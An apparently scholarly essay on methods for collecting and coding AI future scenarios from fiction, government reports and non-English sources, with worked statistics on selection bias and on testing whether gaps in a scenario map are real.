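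Reports on AI concentrate on capabilities, markets and policy, and usually include little about what living with the technology would be like, which is novelists' main subject. The recent novels reviewed in *Literary AI* deal with racial profiling, surveillance, lost work and the use of AI by armies and the sex industry. An older example is Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), which Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues discuss in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022). Hoshi was wrong about the equipment, imagining an AI that runs on telephone networks inside buildings, but he anticipated much of the social outcome, including something like online recommendations and ratings.

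If the target population is everything published, such stories clearly belong. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute gives a practical reason for wanting them: "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine."

Fiction also shapes what people expect. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue that popular ideas about AI can affect how people develop, deploy and regulate it, even when those ideas bear little relation to the real technology. For example, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner took the name iRobot from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, and a robot charter at Chiba University in Japan refers to his Three Laws of Robotics. This argument applies to a collection of the futures the public encounters, where a film's plausibility doesn't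 matter. In *AI at war on screen*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) accordingly treats popular films as widely circulating texts, not as predictions.

The main objection is that plots need conflict, so an author who imagines a calm, well-run world still has to make something go wrong in it. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, encountered the effect of this when they used a language model to turn science fiction into rules of conduct for robots. From *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play about a robot revolt, the model derived a rule against starting violence "unless in immediate self-defense". They had expected some bias of this kind because so many of the stories are about fighting. The share of disasters in a set of novels is therefore poor evidence of how likely their authors think disaster is, and quiet futures may be missing only because they make dull books.

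Fiction writers also don't claim that their stories are plausible. Osawa and colleagues point out that these writers aim mainly to entertain and are rarely technical professionals. Even the Three Laws are a narrative device, and most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the laws alone. This is a good reason to leave most fiction out of a collection of futures that specialists take seriously, or that reach decision-makers. A novel can still qualify if specialists have responded to it at length or a ministry has used it. The objection carries less weight for the widest population. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) says that fiction lets the public reason about whether a scenario is plausible, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider odd ones. It also warns that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence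 in useful applications.

### A collection of originals

Osawa and colleagues took unusual care over selection. The team used the Science Fiction Hall of Fame to limit the scope of its literature review, but it found AI in fiction too varied to rely on an existing standard alone. Searching for the term "AI" would not have worked either, because many of the stories are older than the term. The team instead held online discussions with 15 members of Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, a writers' association, and chose seven of them, six critics and one writer, who between them covered Japanese and foreign work, comics, young adult novels, film and drama. After a half-day meeting with the researchers, the group set three priorities:

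- **Diversity:** the selection should not lean towards one period or medium.
- **Impact:** works with a large social impact should be included, though a work with little impact could qualify if it was unusual.
- **Uniqueness:** if several AIs are alike, keep the original. If one work contains several AIs, keep the most distinctive.

The experts supplied 115 AI systems, from a human cyborg in a 1912 story by Jaroslav Hašek to an AI controlled by slime mould in a 2019 Japanese story. Of these, 55 came from Japan, 52 from the United States, three from the UK, two from Poland and one from what is now the Czech Republic, and two were released worldwide. Ninety-three first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, seven in films and three in plays. The paper acknowledges the tilt towards Japanese and American novels. Priorities alone could not prevent it, because the experts all lived in Japan and could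 only suggest works they knew.

Two experts scored each system on features such as friendliness, consciousness and language ability, using a five-step scale from 0 to 1. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86). A clustering method then sorted the systems into four groups.

| Cluster | Number | Typical features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Human shape, conscious, good with language | Astro Boy |
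| Buddy | 26 | Conscious, but built into a vehicle or other tool | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked, general abilities, less of a body | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | Inflexible, little language or learning | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

This is useful as a list of types. A researcher who had thought of AI in fiction as androids and killer computers would learn that intelligent vehicles form their own group, and could check whether any report describes a future built around them.

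But the table cannot show how common each type is in fiction generally. The human type is the most common among the 115 systems that Osawa and colleagues studied, at 40 per cent, but this is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere, because the uniqueness rule removes the repetition that makes a type common. Suppose there are 100 stories, of which 80 are variations on eight ideas about human-like robots and 20 are variations on eight ideas about AI as infrastructure. If the rule keeps one story per idea, the two types will look equally common.

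| | All stories | Originals only |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like robots | 80 | 8 |
| Infrastructure | 20 | 8 |
| Share of human-like robots | 80% | 50% |

The uniqueness rule can also leave many apparent gaps in the types of future a collection covers, even if the collection includes every type of AI. The experts judged uniqueness by the AI itself, so the rule would exclude a later novel with a familiar kind of android even if its society was new. Suppose that one company owns every android in the original, while anyone can build one in the later novel. Excluding the later novel removes a future with dispersed control. The team recorded 20 items for each AI, but none of them shows how fast AI progressed or who controls it. The closest is the number of people or organisations that made the AI, which the team decided did not suit a numerical scale.

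Keeping originals should help the collection show when a type of AI first appeared, provided the experts know the relevant works. All the infrastructure AIs in the study date from 1970 or later, which the authors connect with the spread of computers and telecommunications. Yet in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, published in 1966, a self-aware computer runs much of a lunar colony. Either the experts left it out or the clustering put it in another group. Counts by period are also uncertain, since the article's text gives 14 works before 1945, 64 from then until 1995 and 37 later, while its table gives 12, 74 and 29.

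The article presents *Beatless*, a novel about AI after it has far surpassed humans, as a key story for people designing future AI. Satoshi Hase, who wrote the novel, also co-wrote the article. The novel may well deserve its place, but a compiler who has written scenarios should let somebody else decide whether to include them.

### When sequels count separately

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) did not use a uniqueness rule. They searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) with keywords related to robots and AI, found 113 films and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. Software then grouped passages that used similar words into six classes.

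Several of these classes look a lot like film series. *Star Wars* dominates the "support" class, which holds 22 per cent of the classified text and has "imperial" and "falcon" among its typical words. The *Terminator* films make up most of "antagonist" (27 per cent), and the *Matrix* trilogy makes up most of "rule" (12 per cent), for which "matrix" and "phone" are typical. Sequels reuse names, places and props, so software that sorts by vocabulary will tend to group them together. If the team had kept only one film from each series, "rule" might not have appeared. The percentages are shares of text passages, so a film with a longer synopsis counts for more.

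Keyword searches also let in films that are not about the future. One of the 113 is *The Imitation Game*, which is about Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. The searches miss films as well. The team set out to identify every film dealing with AI, but in *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues found 142 among popular and prize-winning films alone.

That study, on the gender of AI scientists in films from 1920 to 2020, is a better model because it reports each step of its selection.

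| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Films chosen for revenue or prizes | 1,413 |
| Films that feature AI | 142 |
| Films that show or mention who made the AI | 86 |
| AI makers in those films | 116 |
| Female makers | 9 |

These steps show that the headline result, 8 per cent female, applies to influential films. Cave and colleagues chose films by revenue and prizes, which made sense because they wanted to know which stereotypes reach the public. The steps also help a researcher studying control. In the 86 films that show who made the AI, the maker was a corporation in 32 and a military organisation in 10. The other 56 AI films don't show who made it, so she would have to code them as "not stated" rather than as worlds where nobody is in charge.

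The same study shows that a gap in film can be absent in print. Its earliest film with a female AI creator dates from 1997. Another of its nine female creators is Susan Calvin, from the 2004 film *I, Robot*, who was already the leading robot expert in Asimov's 1950 book. Coding only films would date her more than half a century too late.

### Where the four hopes and fears come from

Cave and Dihal's 2019 article is broader than the film studies. They surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope and a matching fear.

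| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Before using these eight categories as the codes for a gap map, the researcher should ask whether another 300 works would have produced different ones. The article's abstract gives neither a selection rule nor the languages of the works. Of the 19 stories, films and episodes in the article's reference list, all are in English except *R.U.R.* and the ancient Greek *Argonautica*, though these 19 may not be typical of the whole survey.

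For themes that are reasonably common in the kind of works Cave and Dihal surveyed, the choice of works probably made little difference. If a theme appears in one work in a hundred, 300 random draws would miss it only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). But if the theme belongs to a tradition they did not draw on, they would have missed it however many works they read. They evidently take that possibility seriously, since they later edited a book about it, *Imagining AI* (2023), on the grounds that Hollywood dominates perceptions of AI while visions of intelligent machines vary greatly between cultures.

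The Japanese study suggests one possible missing pair, the hope of living with AIs as equals and the fear of mistreating them. Osawa and colleagues read human-like robots largely as stand-ins for people from other cultures, with roots in stories about slavery and racial discrimination. A coder would have trouble placing a story about this hope or fear, because all four existing pairs concern what AI does for people or to them. The coder could file it under "uprising", since mistreated robots often rebel, but that would lose the reason for the rebellion.

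Researchers at the same Japanese university, the University of Tsukuba, have since studied that relationship directly. The university's January 2026 announcement, *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction*, describes an analysis of AI characters in films, animation, literature and games. The characters' roles range from simple tools through supporters and collaborative companions to equal partners and agents with goals of their own. These roles would make a good coding variable, but the announcement can't support a claim about which ones are common or missing, because it gives neither the number of works nor the rule for choosing them.

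Cave and Dihal also mixed fiction with non-fiction, which is sensible for building categories but makes it harder to tell which kind of source a category came from. Non-fiction authors such as Ray Kurzweil have written at length about living forever. If most of the evidence for "immortality" came from writers like him, that category could be missing from a map based on fiction alone.

### How fame-based lists repeat themselves

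Many studies choose fiction by fame. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) kept films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb, which left nine. *Metaphors of symbiosis* (Molesworth et al., 2025) interpreted 15 popular films, including *RoboCop* and *WALL-E*. The newsletter Stat Significant ranked films by how often other Wikipedia pages link to them, and the results were mostly post-*Star Wars* science fiction from the 1970s and 1980s and more recent franchises.

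A threshold such as 200,000 votes lets anyone repeat the search, though the list will grow as people keep voting. It also suits a collection of what the public encounters. It is much less suitable for finding futures that nobody has described, because a description in an obscure novel counts as much as one in a famous novel.

Jordan (2019), in *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, shows how narrow the set of famous works is. He searched the digital library of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for papers containing "science fiction", narrowed the results to 1,647 and coded a random sample of 500. The works and people mentioned most often were mainly Western and from the twentieth century, including Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, *Star Trek*, *Star Wars* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The papers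 referred to films more often than to books.

The usual ways of finding texts lead a compiler back to the same works. References in AI papers lead to the works computer scientists remember, and experts will probably name similar titles. Even a list compiled by hand of works relevant to AI, like the one from AI Impacts, starts with works its compilers had heard of. When these lists overlap, the search will look nearly complete, even if it has missed lesser-known works.

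Choosing stories by fame can also distort what a collection shows. Suppose there are 1,000 AI stories, and AI rebels in 300 of them. If 15 per cent of the stories with a rebellion become famous and only 5 per cent of the rest do, there will be 45 famous stories with a rebellion and 35 without. AI then rebels in 56 per cent of the famous stories but 30 per cent of all stories. Combining three fame-based lists would not help, since all three would draw on the same 80 stories.

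Sermanet and colleagues asked a language model to list science fiction in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The model listed 824 works, far more than any of the film studies covered, but the list presumably favors the works people have written about most. The model then described the key scenes without the original texts. The team found that it gave the wrong motive for the nuclear strike in *The Terminator*, one of the best-known plots in the genre, so its description of an obscure novel is unlikely to be good enough for coding. The list also includes 95 scientific books, which a researcher would want to keep apart from the fiction.

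In their test set, people approved of what the fictional machine did only 21.2 per cent of the time. But the cluster averages from Osawa and colleagues imply a mean friendliness of about 0.73 out of 1 for their 115 systems. The two studies measure different things, since a friendly machine can make one terrible decision. Selection probably also explains some of the contrast, because asking for ethically significant decisions brings up moments of crisis, whereas asking critics for distinctive AIs also brings up robots that do housework.

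Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars about which stories dominate discussion of AI and which are missing. The alternatives they discussed included cooking and cleaning, friendship, and care for the elderly. Yet in the Japanese study, housework was the most common task among the human-like AIs (11 of 46). The two findings don't flatly contradict each other, because the scholars may have wanted something more realistic than a robot maid. Chubb and colleagues also state that they studied experts' beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Still, a researcher who took the interviews as a list of gaps would have asked for some stories that already exist.

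### Drawing fiction by a stated rule

A better approach is to start from a list made for another purpose, such as a bibliography or a prize shortlist, and to write down the rule for drawing from it. Piper's CONLIT, a collection of contemporary English-language narratives, is one such list. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), it holds 1,934 volumes of novel-like fiction in nine genres, including science fiction, bestsellers and 258 novels that won or were shortlisted for major literary prizes. Each group suits a different target population. Bestsellers are closest to what the public reads, while a broad bibliography is better for finding anything published. CONLIT stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a compiler would need other lists for later years and for fiction in other languages.

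The procedure could go as follows:

1. Choose the list and the years, for example every novel on the shortlists of two named science fiction prizes from 2015 to 2025.
2. Apply the same inclusion rule as for reports, but without any requirement for evidence or plausibility.
3. Code every novel that qualifies, or draw some at random if there are too many.
4. Treat sequels and adaptations as versions of one work, by the same rules as revised reports.
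5. Draw a separate map for fiction and compare it with the map for reports.

Drawing novels at random saves reading time but can miss rare scenarios. If 90 novels qualify and two of them combine fast progress with dispersed control, a random sample of 40 would miss both about 31 per cent of the time. For a gap map, it is worth reading all 90 if possible, or at least detailed summaries of those outside the sample.

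Many stories begin long after AI has changed the world. *WALL-E* takes place in 2805, and a coder can't tell from it whether AI took five years or five centuries to develop. Like a short sketch in an essay, such a story counts only for the variables it specifies. Coders should also record the ordinary state of a fictional world separately from the crisis that drives the plot. If AI has run a city well for fifty years and fails in the first chapter, a single code for "outcome" would record the disaster but not the fifty years of working AI infrastructure.

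Merging the two maps too early produces numbers that describe neither source. Suppose AI turns against people in 6 of 30 reports (20 per cent) and 54 of 90 novels (60 per cent). The merged share is 50 per cent. If she had coded only 30 novels and found the same 60 per cent, the merged share would have been 40 per cent. The difference comes entirely from how many novels she had time to read, so the shares for reports and novels should stay separate.

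To look for gaps, the researcher can merge the two maps after comparing them, provided she marks where each text came from. If only novels fill a cell, somebody has imagined that future, but a planner may still need a report that works out how it would come about. If only reports fill it, novelists may have found it too dull for a plot. A cell that is empty on both maps is a better candidate for a real gap than one identified from either map alone, as long as her novels were not just the famous ones.

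## Scenarios in languages other than English

A cell that is empty in the maps of both reports and novels may still contain many scenarios written in another language. If the researcher collected only English texts, both maps share that limitation, and their agreement is weak evidence about what people have written in Japanese, Arabic or Portuguese.

### Three ways to lose a text

A researcher can omit a non-English scenario because she never searched for it, found it but could not read it, or read only what someone had chosen to translate. Each cause has a different remedy, so she should record them separately.

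Translating English search terms is often not enough to find a text. NEDO's *デジタル社会の将来像* (2025), from a Japanese government agency for energy and industrial technology, contains ten short scenes of future life, most of them involving AI. Its title means roughly "a picture of the future digital society" and includes neither "AI" nor "scenario". Other Japanese AI scenarios appear in general surveys of science and technology. According to the science journalist 小岩井 (2026), the five research topics rated most important in the latest national survey were battery recycling, urban flood control, warnings of levee failure, protecting control systems from intruders, and weather forecasting. AI and robots are central to the survey's scenarios, but someone looking for AI would have little reason to read past that list.

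A search can also return translations of texts from elsewhere. UNCPGA's *인공 일반 지능(AGI)으로의 전환 거버넌스* (2025) is a Korean translation of a report for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, and the researcher should record it as a version of the original. Other results are not scenarios. For example, a report on AGI from the Korean research institute ETRI reviews definitions, company strategies and technical requirements but describes no connected course of events.

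KIHASA's *인공지능(AI) 시대, 우리는 어떤 사회를 설계할 것인가?* (2026) contains scenarios that a researcher might find but be unable to read. It is the proceedings of a June 2026 forum held by the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs (KIHASA), where Choi Young-jun of Yonsei University presented scenarios of an AI society. The proceedings seem to reproduce his slides as images and the discussants' papers as ordinary text, so translation software that works only on text would translate the replies and skip the scenarios. The replies mention that Choi contrasted a society of abundance and leisure with one of abundance and deep inequality, but they don't explain how either comes about. Text recognition software might recover the slides, or the researcher could ask Choi for them.

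Translation is the hardest filter to notice because translated texts look like any others. Publishers who pay for a translation need foreign readers to buy it, so they favour authors already known abroad, plots that need little local knowledge, and stories that match what foreigners expect of the country. Suppose a language has 60 stories about robot companions and 60 about AI in village government, and publishers translate eight of the companion stories and none of the village ones. Someone who reads only English would wrongly report that the language has no stories about AI in village government.

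A single translator's taste can also bias the sample. Nummi (2022), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, analysed two stories, one by Fei Dao and one by Xia Jia, to learn about Chinese visions of AI. Ken Liu translated both, so their similarities may reflect his choices as much as Chinese fiction. Nummi also draws on other scholars' accounts to describe a very different work, Han Song's novel *Red Star Over America* (2000). The novel is set in 2066, when the United States is in a second civil war and China has become a superpower by submitting to an AI called Amando, which can predetermine everyone's life and tries to keep people happy. Summaries like this can lead a researcher to scenarios that a search of translated fiction would miss.

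Contest organisers can apply the same filter, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2024 when it required an English version of every entry.

### What some Japanese and Korean reports describe

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run a foresight survey about every five years since 1971. *第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査* (岡村, 小倉 and 黒木, 2025) describes the scenario part of the twelfth survey, in which 46 researchers and practitioners worked in four groups. Each group wrote a scenario of collapse, one of continued growth and one of transformation, for a total of 12 scenarios looking towards 2045–2055. Forty members of the public, from teenagers to people over 70, commented on the drafts.

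In the transformation scenarios, robots do 70 per cent of the work, and people keep the rest to leave room for original ideas. Caring for others becomes the centre of working life. Intellectual property left by the dead supports a universal basic income. AI helps citizens reach agreement, and a small central government works alongside many dispersed governing bodies.

"Dispersed governance" in these scenarios refers to government, and the paper doesn't specify who builds or owns the AI, so the right code for that variable is "not stated". A coder who saw the phrase in a machine translation might put the scenarios in the cell for fast progress and dispersed control. The scenarios do add something on adoption, because people in them could automate more but prefer not to, whereas in the Foresight Institute's tool scenario the AI itself is limited.

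The conference paper describes only the transformation scenarios in detail. A collapse scenario in which dependence on AI destroys creativity gets just a few words. The researcher should code from the full report, which according to 小岩井 came out in March 2026, because if she used the paper alone, she would record four hopeful futures and almost nothing about the other eight.

NEDO's scenes show more modest technology. A couple in 2036 rent a household robot for 30,000 yen a month, and in 2040 an AI sets each pupil's work at a Tokyo primary school. In an undated scene, an AI engineer finds a software bug within an hour. In the scene closest to dispersed control, a mayor runs a town through a decentralised autonomous organisation, and residents and outsiders hold tokens that let them take part in decisions. As in the NISTEP scenarios, the government is dispersed rather than the AI.

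NEDO's team dropped scenes if similar ideas were already under discussion elsewhere, so widely discussed futures may be missing from its set. The team credits Microsoft's AI for three of the scenes but doesn't specify whether the AI produced the text, the pictures or both.

NEDO also acknowledges using the Japanese edition of *AI 2041*, a book of ten stories with commentary by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan. The book reached Korean readers too. *The Future of the AI Era... Shaped by Humanity*, a column in The Asia Business Daily, describes the book's world, where every child has a personal AI partner by the age of four. In NEDO's first scene, a father gives his 13-year-old an AI companion that helps with homework and listens to problems. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but scenarios in two languages are not independent if both draw on the same international book. Such links are easy to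 miss when the texts use different scripts, and NEDO's footnote also gets Lee's name wrong.

Mitsubishi Research Institute's *新・未来社会構想* (2025) is a set of proposals for Japan in 2040. They include giving every worker AI as a partner and using AI to raise productivity in health care, elderly care and infrastructure as the population shrinks. The researcher should include it, tagged as a recommendation, only if the full text narrates how these changes happen.

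The Korean proceedings contain a sketch that a coder can use, although the slides are unreadable. Kim Ki-tae, one of the discussants, imagines AI replacing most necessary human labour. Wages disappear, and with them the contributions that fund pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits. The outcome could range from a few owners keeping everything AI produces to citizens living well without having to earn a living. Kim adapted the paper from a chapter of a forthcoming book, so the paper and the chapter should count as one entry.

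| Source | Horizon | What AI does | Who controls the AI | What it may add to the English sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISTEP, twelfth survey | 2045–2055 | Robots do 70% of the work | Not stated | People choose to leave work unautomated |
| NEDO | 2036 and 2040 in two scenes | Assists, teaches, cleans, fixes software | Mostly the firms that supply it | A town governs itself through tokens |
| Mitsubishi Research Institute | 2040 | Works as everyone's partner | Not stated | AI makes up for a shrinking population |
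| KIHASA, Kim's paper | None | Most necessary work | A few owners, or society | Social insurance loses its funding |

None of the four clearly fills the cell for fast progress with dispersed control. Kim's hopeful version comes closest, but in it people share what AI produces, which could happen even if one company ran the technology. The last column is tentative because nobody appears to have published a coded collection of English scenarios. It compares the four only with the few English sets already discussed, and any of these ideas could appear in an English text outside those sets.

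The table also has very little about rivalry between states, whereas the Centre for Future Generations lists geopolitics and security among its main themes. NISTEP's *科学技術予測調査について* (2019), on the plan for the eleventh survey, sets a fixed assumption of no world war, no catastrophic disaster and no major change in international relations. NISTEP's *「第 11 回科学技術予測調査」の公表について* (2019) announced 50 pictures of Japanese society from workshops held under that assumption. If none of them shows a war, that is because the assumption excluded it, and it doesn't show that Japanese institutions don't think about war.

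### What comparisons between regions can offer

The largest effort to compare AI stories across regions, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives* project, began in 2018. It planned ten workshops, each in a different region outside the UK and North America, and invited science fiction scholars, AI researchers, artists, philosophers, writers and anthropologists. Its funders included DeepMind's ethics unit and Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose *Global AI Narratives* page says that the United States and Europe dominate academic and policy discussion of AI.

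The project led to Cave and Dihal's book *Imagining AI*, which covers ancient philosophy, comics, novels and policy documents. It has chapters on evil and funny robots in Soviet science fiction, resistance to algorithmic racism in Brazilian Afrofuturism, attempts to engineer robots "with heart" in Japan, and intelligent infrastructure in Singapore. Another chapter compares the words for AI in several language groups. *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI* (Ho and Hoang, 2024) describes these words as carrying different values. It also mentions a story by the Chinese writer Shuang Chimu in which three laws of robotics require robots to observe propriety. Asimov's laws are about harm, obedience and survival, so a coding scheme based on them would have no category for propriety.

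The book is an excellent source of new codes. It can't provide frequencies, because experts chose the material and the chapters differ widely in scope. One covers a single Italian comic, another a hundred years of Russian robots, and a third the whole Middle East and North Africa. Four chapters are about China, which reflects the editors' plan rather than the number of Chinese scenarios. In a search, the book is most useful as a list of leads, because the chapters on Chile, Brazil, France and the Arab world name works and scholars that an English keyword search would probably miss.

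### One country, several views

One objection to comparisons like these is that they distort a country's views of AI by treating them as a single view. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) introduces a special issue that contains good evidence for this objection. Yi Yang compared people within China's internet industry and found that leading entrepreneurs present AI as the foundation of a new era, workers think about what it means for their jobs, and satirists mock the authority of the big companies. Jiaxi Hou found ambiguity and inconsistency between central and local government plans for the metaverse, in which AI plays a part. Diletta Fabiani concluded that Japan's government is promoting AI more than its population is. A collection of Japanese government reports would therefore be a poor guide to what Japanese people expect.

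Even Schneider and Yu, after summarising this variety, generalise about Asian perspectives, writing that they value "relational ethics, moral governance, and social harmony".

Official reports show how a collection of scenarios could lead to this mistake. The British government left largely benign futures out of its first set, while Japan's NISTEP started from futures that young people and other citizens said they wanted. A researcher who coded both for mood might report that the Japanese are hopeful about AI and the British are worried, when the difference came from the instructions for writing the scenarios.

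Differences between languages are one of the reasons for searching in them, so the researcher should still make comparisons. But she should compare like with like, such as one ministry's scenarios with another's, and check the rules under which each set was drafted. She should also record the author's country, employer and intended readers separately from the language, because Spanish, Arabic and French are each the language of many countries, and many Indian and Singaporean authors write in English. She should then attribute a result to "12 scenarios from one Japanese institute" rather than to "the Japanese view".

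### How convenience sets the balance

A collection that deliberately includes two languages can still contain very little of one. *COSMIC 1001* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation that generates fictional news about space. The team, based in China, gave it a store of 278,973 pieces of science fiction from English and Chinese sources.

| Source group | Items | Share | Share without community stories |
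|---|---|---|---|
| Community-written stories | 272,088 | 97.53% | – |
| Classic science fiction | 3,745 | 1.34% | 54% |
| Chinese science fiction and web fiction | 2,540 | 0.91% | 37% |
| Screenplays and other material | 600 | 0.22% | 9% |

The community stories came from existing datasets of prompts paired with stories, which are easy to download in bulk. Adding them cut the share of the Chinese group from 37 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The true share of Chinese text could be higher, because the paper doesn't give the language of the community stories.

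This did little harm to the installation, which used the store only for style and drew on 218 fragments that the team picked by hand. Peng and colleagues wanted variety of genre, not a balance of languages. The same mix would be a serious problem for a gap map, because a random draw of 100 items would have about a 40 per cent chance of including none from the Chinese group.

Experts' knowledge can skew a collection, just as downloads can. For example, the list that Osawa and colleagues obtained from experts living in Japan was mostly Japanese and American.

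### Searching one language at a time

The researcher should search separately in each language, with terms specific to that language. To choose them, she can ask a native speaker who works on technology policy what such texts are usually called, then check the titles of a few known examples. In Japanese, she could search for 将来像 ("picture of the future") and 未来社会 ("future society") as well as the borrowed word for "scenario". She should search the websites of ministries, institutes and publishers in each language, because an English-language database will list mainly texts that someone has already translated or summarised.

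Machine translation is good enough for screening. It can usually show whether a text describes a course of events, and it lets one person get through hundreds of documents. Doubtful cases should go to somebody who reads the language, especially if a cell would be empty without the text. Two such cases are NISTEP's "dispersed governance" and the slogan for its transformation scenarios, 融境・超境による共生. The slogan uses coined words for blurring and crossing boundaries, and software may translate it as nonsense. Even somebody who reads the language can't resolve every problem. Kim, a native speaker, complained that Choi's presentation seemed to confuse "post-scarcity" with merely low scarcity.

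Before searching, the researcher should also set a minimum number of texts per language. The table gives the chance that a random sample includes no text about a particular future.

| Texts read in the language | Future found in 1 text in 5 | Future found in 1 text in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 15 | 4% | 21% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 4% |

Fifteen scenarios per language is a reasonable minimum for noticing common futures, and thirty is better for less common ones, as long as the texts don't all come from one institute. If a language has only eight scenarios and the collector has read them all, the minimum no longer matters, but it is difficult to prove that there are no others.

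Setting a minimum for each language costs money, because each one needs someone who can read it. The order in which languages are added should depend on the target population. A collection meant to represent the scenarios that reach decision-makers in Brussels needs French before Korean, while one meant to represent everything published can hardly omit Chinese. Even the Chinese government's well-known 2017 plan for AI, which Nummi describes as a strategy for leading the field by 2030, would qualify as a scenario only if it narrates how that happens.

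The results should include a log for each language, as in this invented example with a minimum of 15:

| Language | Found | Readable | Already in English | What she can report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 24 | 22 | 5 | Common futures that seem to be missing |
| Korean | 12 | 9 | 1 | Futures that are present, but no gaps |
| Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, French | Not searched | – | – | Nothing |

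Searching in Japanese and Korean gave her 31 texts from those languages instead of six. The last row matters just as much, because readers tend to assume that a map without a language label covers scenarios from the whole world. Hers should be labelled a map of English, Japanese and Korean scenarios.

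## Testing whether a gap is real

A map that names its languages and sources will still have empty cells, many for ordinary reasons. Chance may have left a cell empty, or a rule may have kept texts out of it. The texts may be too few or too alike to support a conclusion. One community may dominate the count, or the scenario may exist in a text that the researcher has not found. By testing for each of these in turn, she can avoid reporting a gap that has a simpler explanation. The numbers in the AI examples are invented.

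### Chance

Suppose the researcher codes 100 scenarios on six yes-or-no variables, such as whether AI progress is fast, whether control is dispersed and whether states go to war. Six variables make 2^6 = 64 cells. If the scenarios fell into the cells evenly and at random, the chance of a given cell being empty would be (63/64)^100, or about 21 per cent. So even if the authors had no blind spots, about 13 of the 64 cells would be empty on average, and usually between 8 and 18.

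More variables make the problem worse. The nine factors that the Centre for Future Generations used give 512 cells, so 100 scenarios must leave at least 412 of them empty. A 64-cell table would need 265 scenarios before the expected number of empty cells fell below one. Three variables give only eight cells, and 100 scenarios would almost never leave one empty by chance. Looking for gaps in two or three variables at a time therefore takes far fewer scenarios.

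Real scenarios are not spread evenly across the cells, which leaves more cells empty. Suppose that on each of the six variables, four in five scenarios have the same value, and that the variables are unrelated. Chance alone would leave about 37 of the 64 cells empty, nearly all of them combinations of several unusual values.

| Unusual values in the combination | Number of cells | Scenarios expected in each | Chance that a cell is empty |
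|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26 | Almost none |
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 15 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.4 | 66% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5 or 6 | 7 | Under 0.03 | 97% or more |

An empty cell would need an explanation if only one of its values were unusual, but not if four were. To estimate how often a cell would be empty by chance in her own collection, the researcher can use a computer to shuffle each column of her coding sheet separately. This keeps the number of fast or hopeful scenarios the same but breaks any link between the variables. If a cell is empty in most of a thousand shuffles, chance is enough to explain the gap. If it is empty in very few, authors seem to be avoiding that combination, either from habit or because they have an argument against it.

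The compiler should also allow for the number of cells checked. If each of 64 cells had a 5 per cent chance of being empty, about three would be empty by chance and could be mistaken for real gaps.

### Rules

The next step is to label the cells that a rule made impossible to fill as "ruled out" rather than "gap". In a collection of the UK government's scenarios, for example, this applies to every cell with new government action.

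Most collections mix sources with different rules, so one source's rule usually weakens the evidence about a cell without making that cell impossible to fill. Suppose 40 of the 100 scenarios come from a contest that required fast progress, no war and a good outcome. Those rules fix three of the six variables, so the contest entries can fall into only eight of the 64 cells. Only the other 60 scenarios provide evidence about the remaining 56. If each of those 60 were equally likely to fall into any of the 64 cells, about 22 cells would be empty by chance, compared with about 13 if the same were true of all 100 scenarios.

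The researcher should therefore record, beside each empty cell, how many scenarios could have filled it, which here is 100 for eight of the cells and 60 for the rest. She should also take into account any stated drafting rule, such as *AI 2027*'s exclusion of individually unlikely shocks. But she should strike out a cell only if a written rule excludes it. If she also struck out cells that she guessed authors would find dull, she could explain away every gap on the map.

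### An upper bound on what the collection missed

Suppose that 60 scenarios could have filled a cell and none did. The future in question may still be fairly common among published scenarios. If its true share is *p*, 60 independent scenarios all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^60. The upper bound is the share at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

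The data are therefore compatible with a share of up to about 5 per cent, which would be 24 texts in a literature of 500 scenarios.

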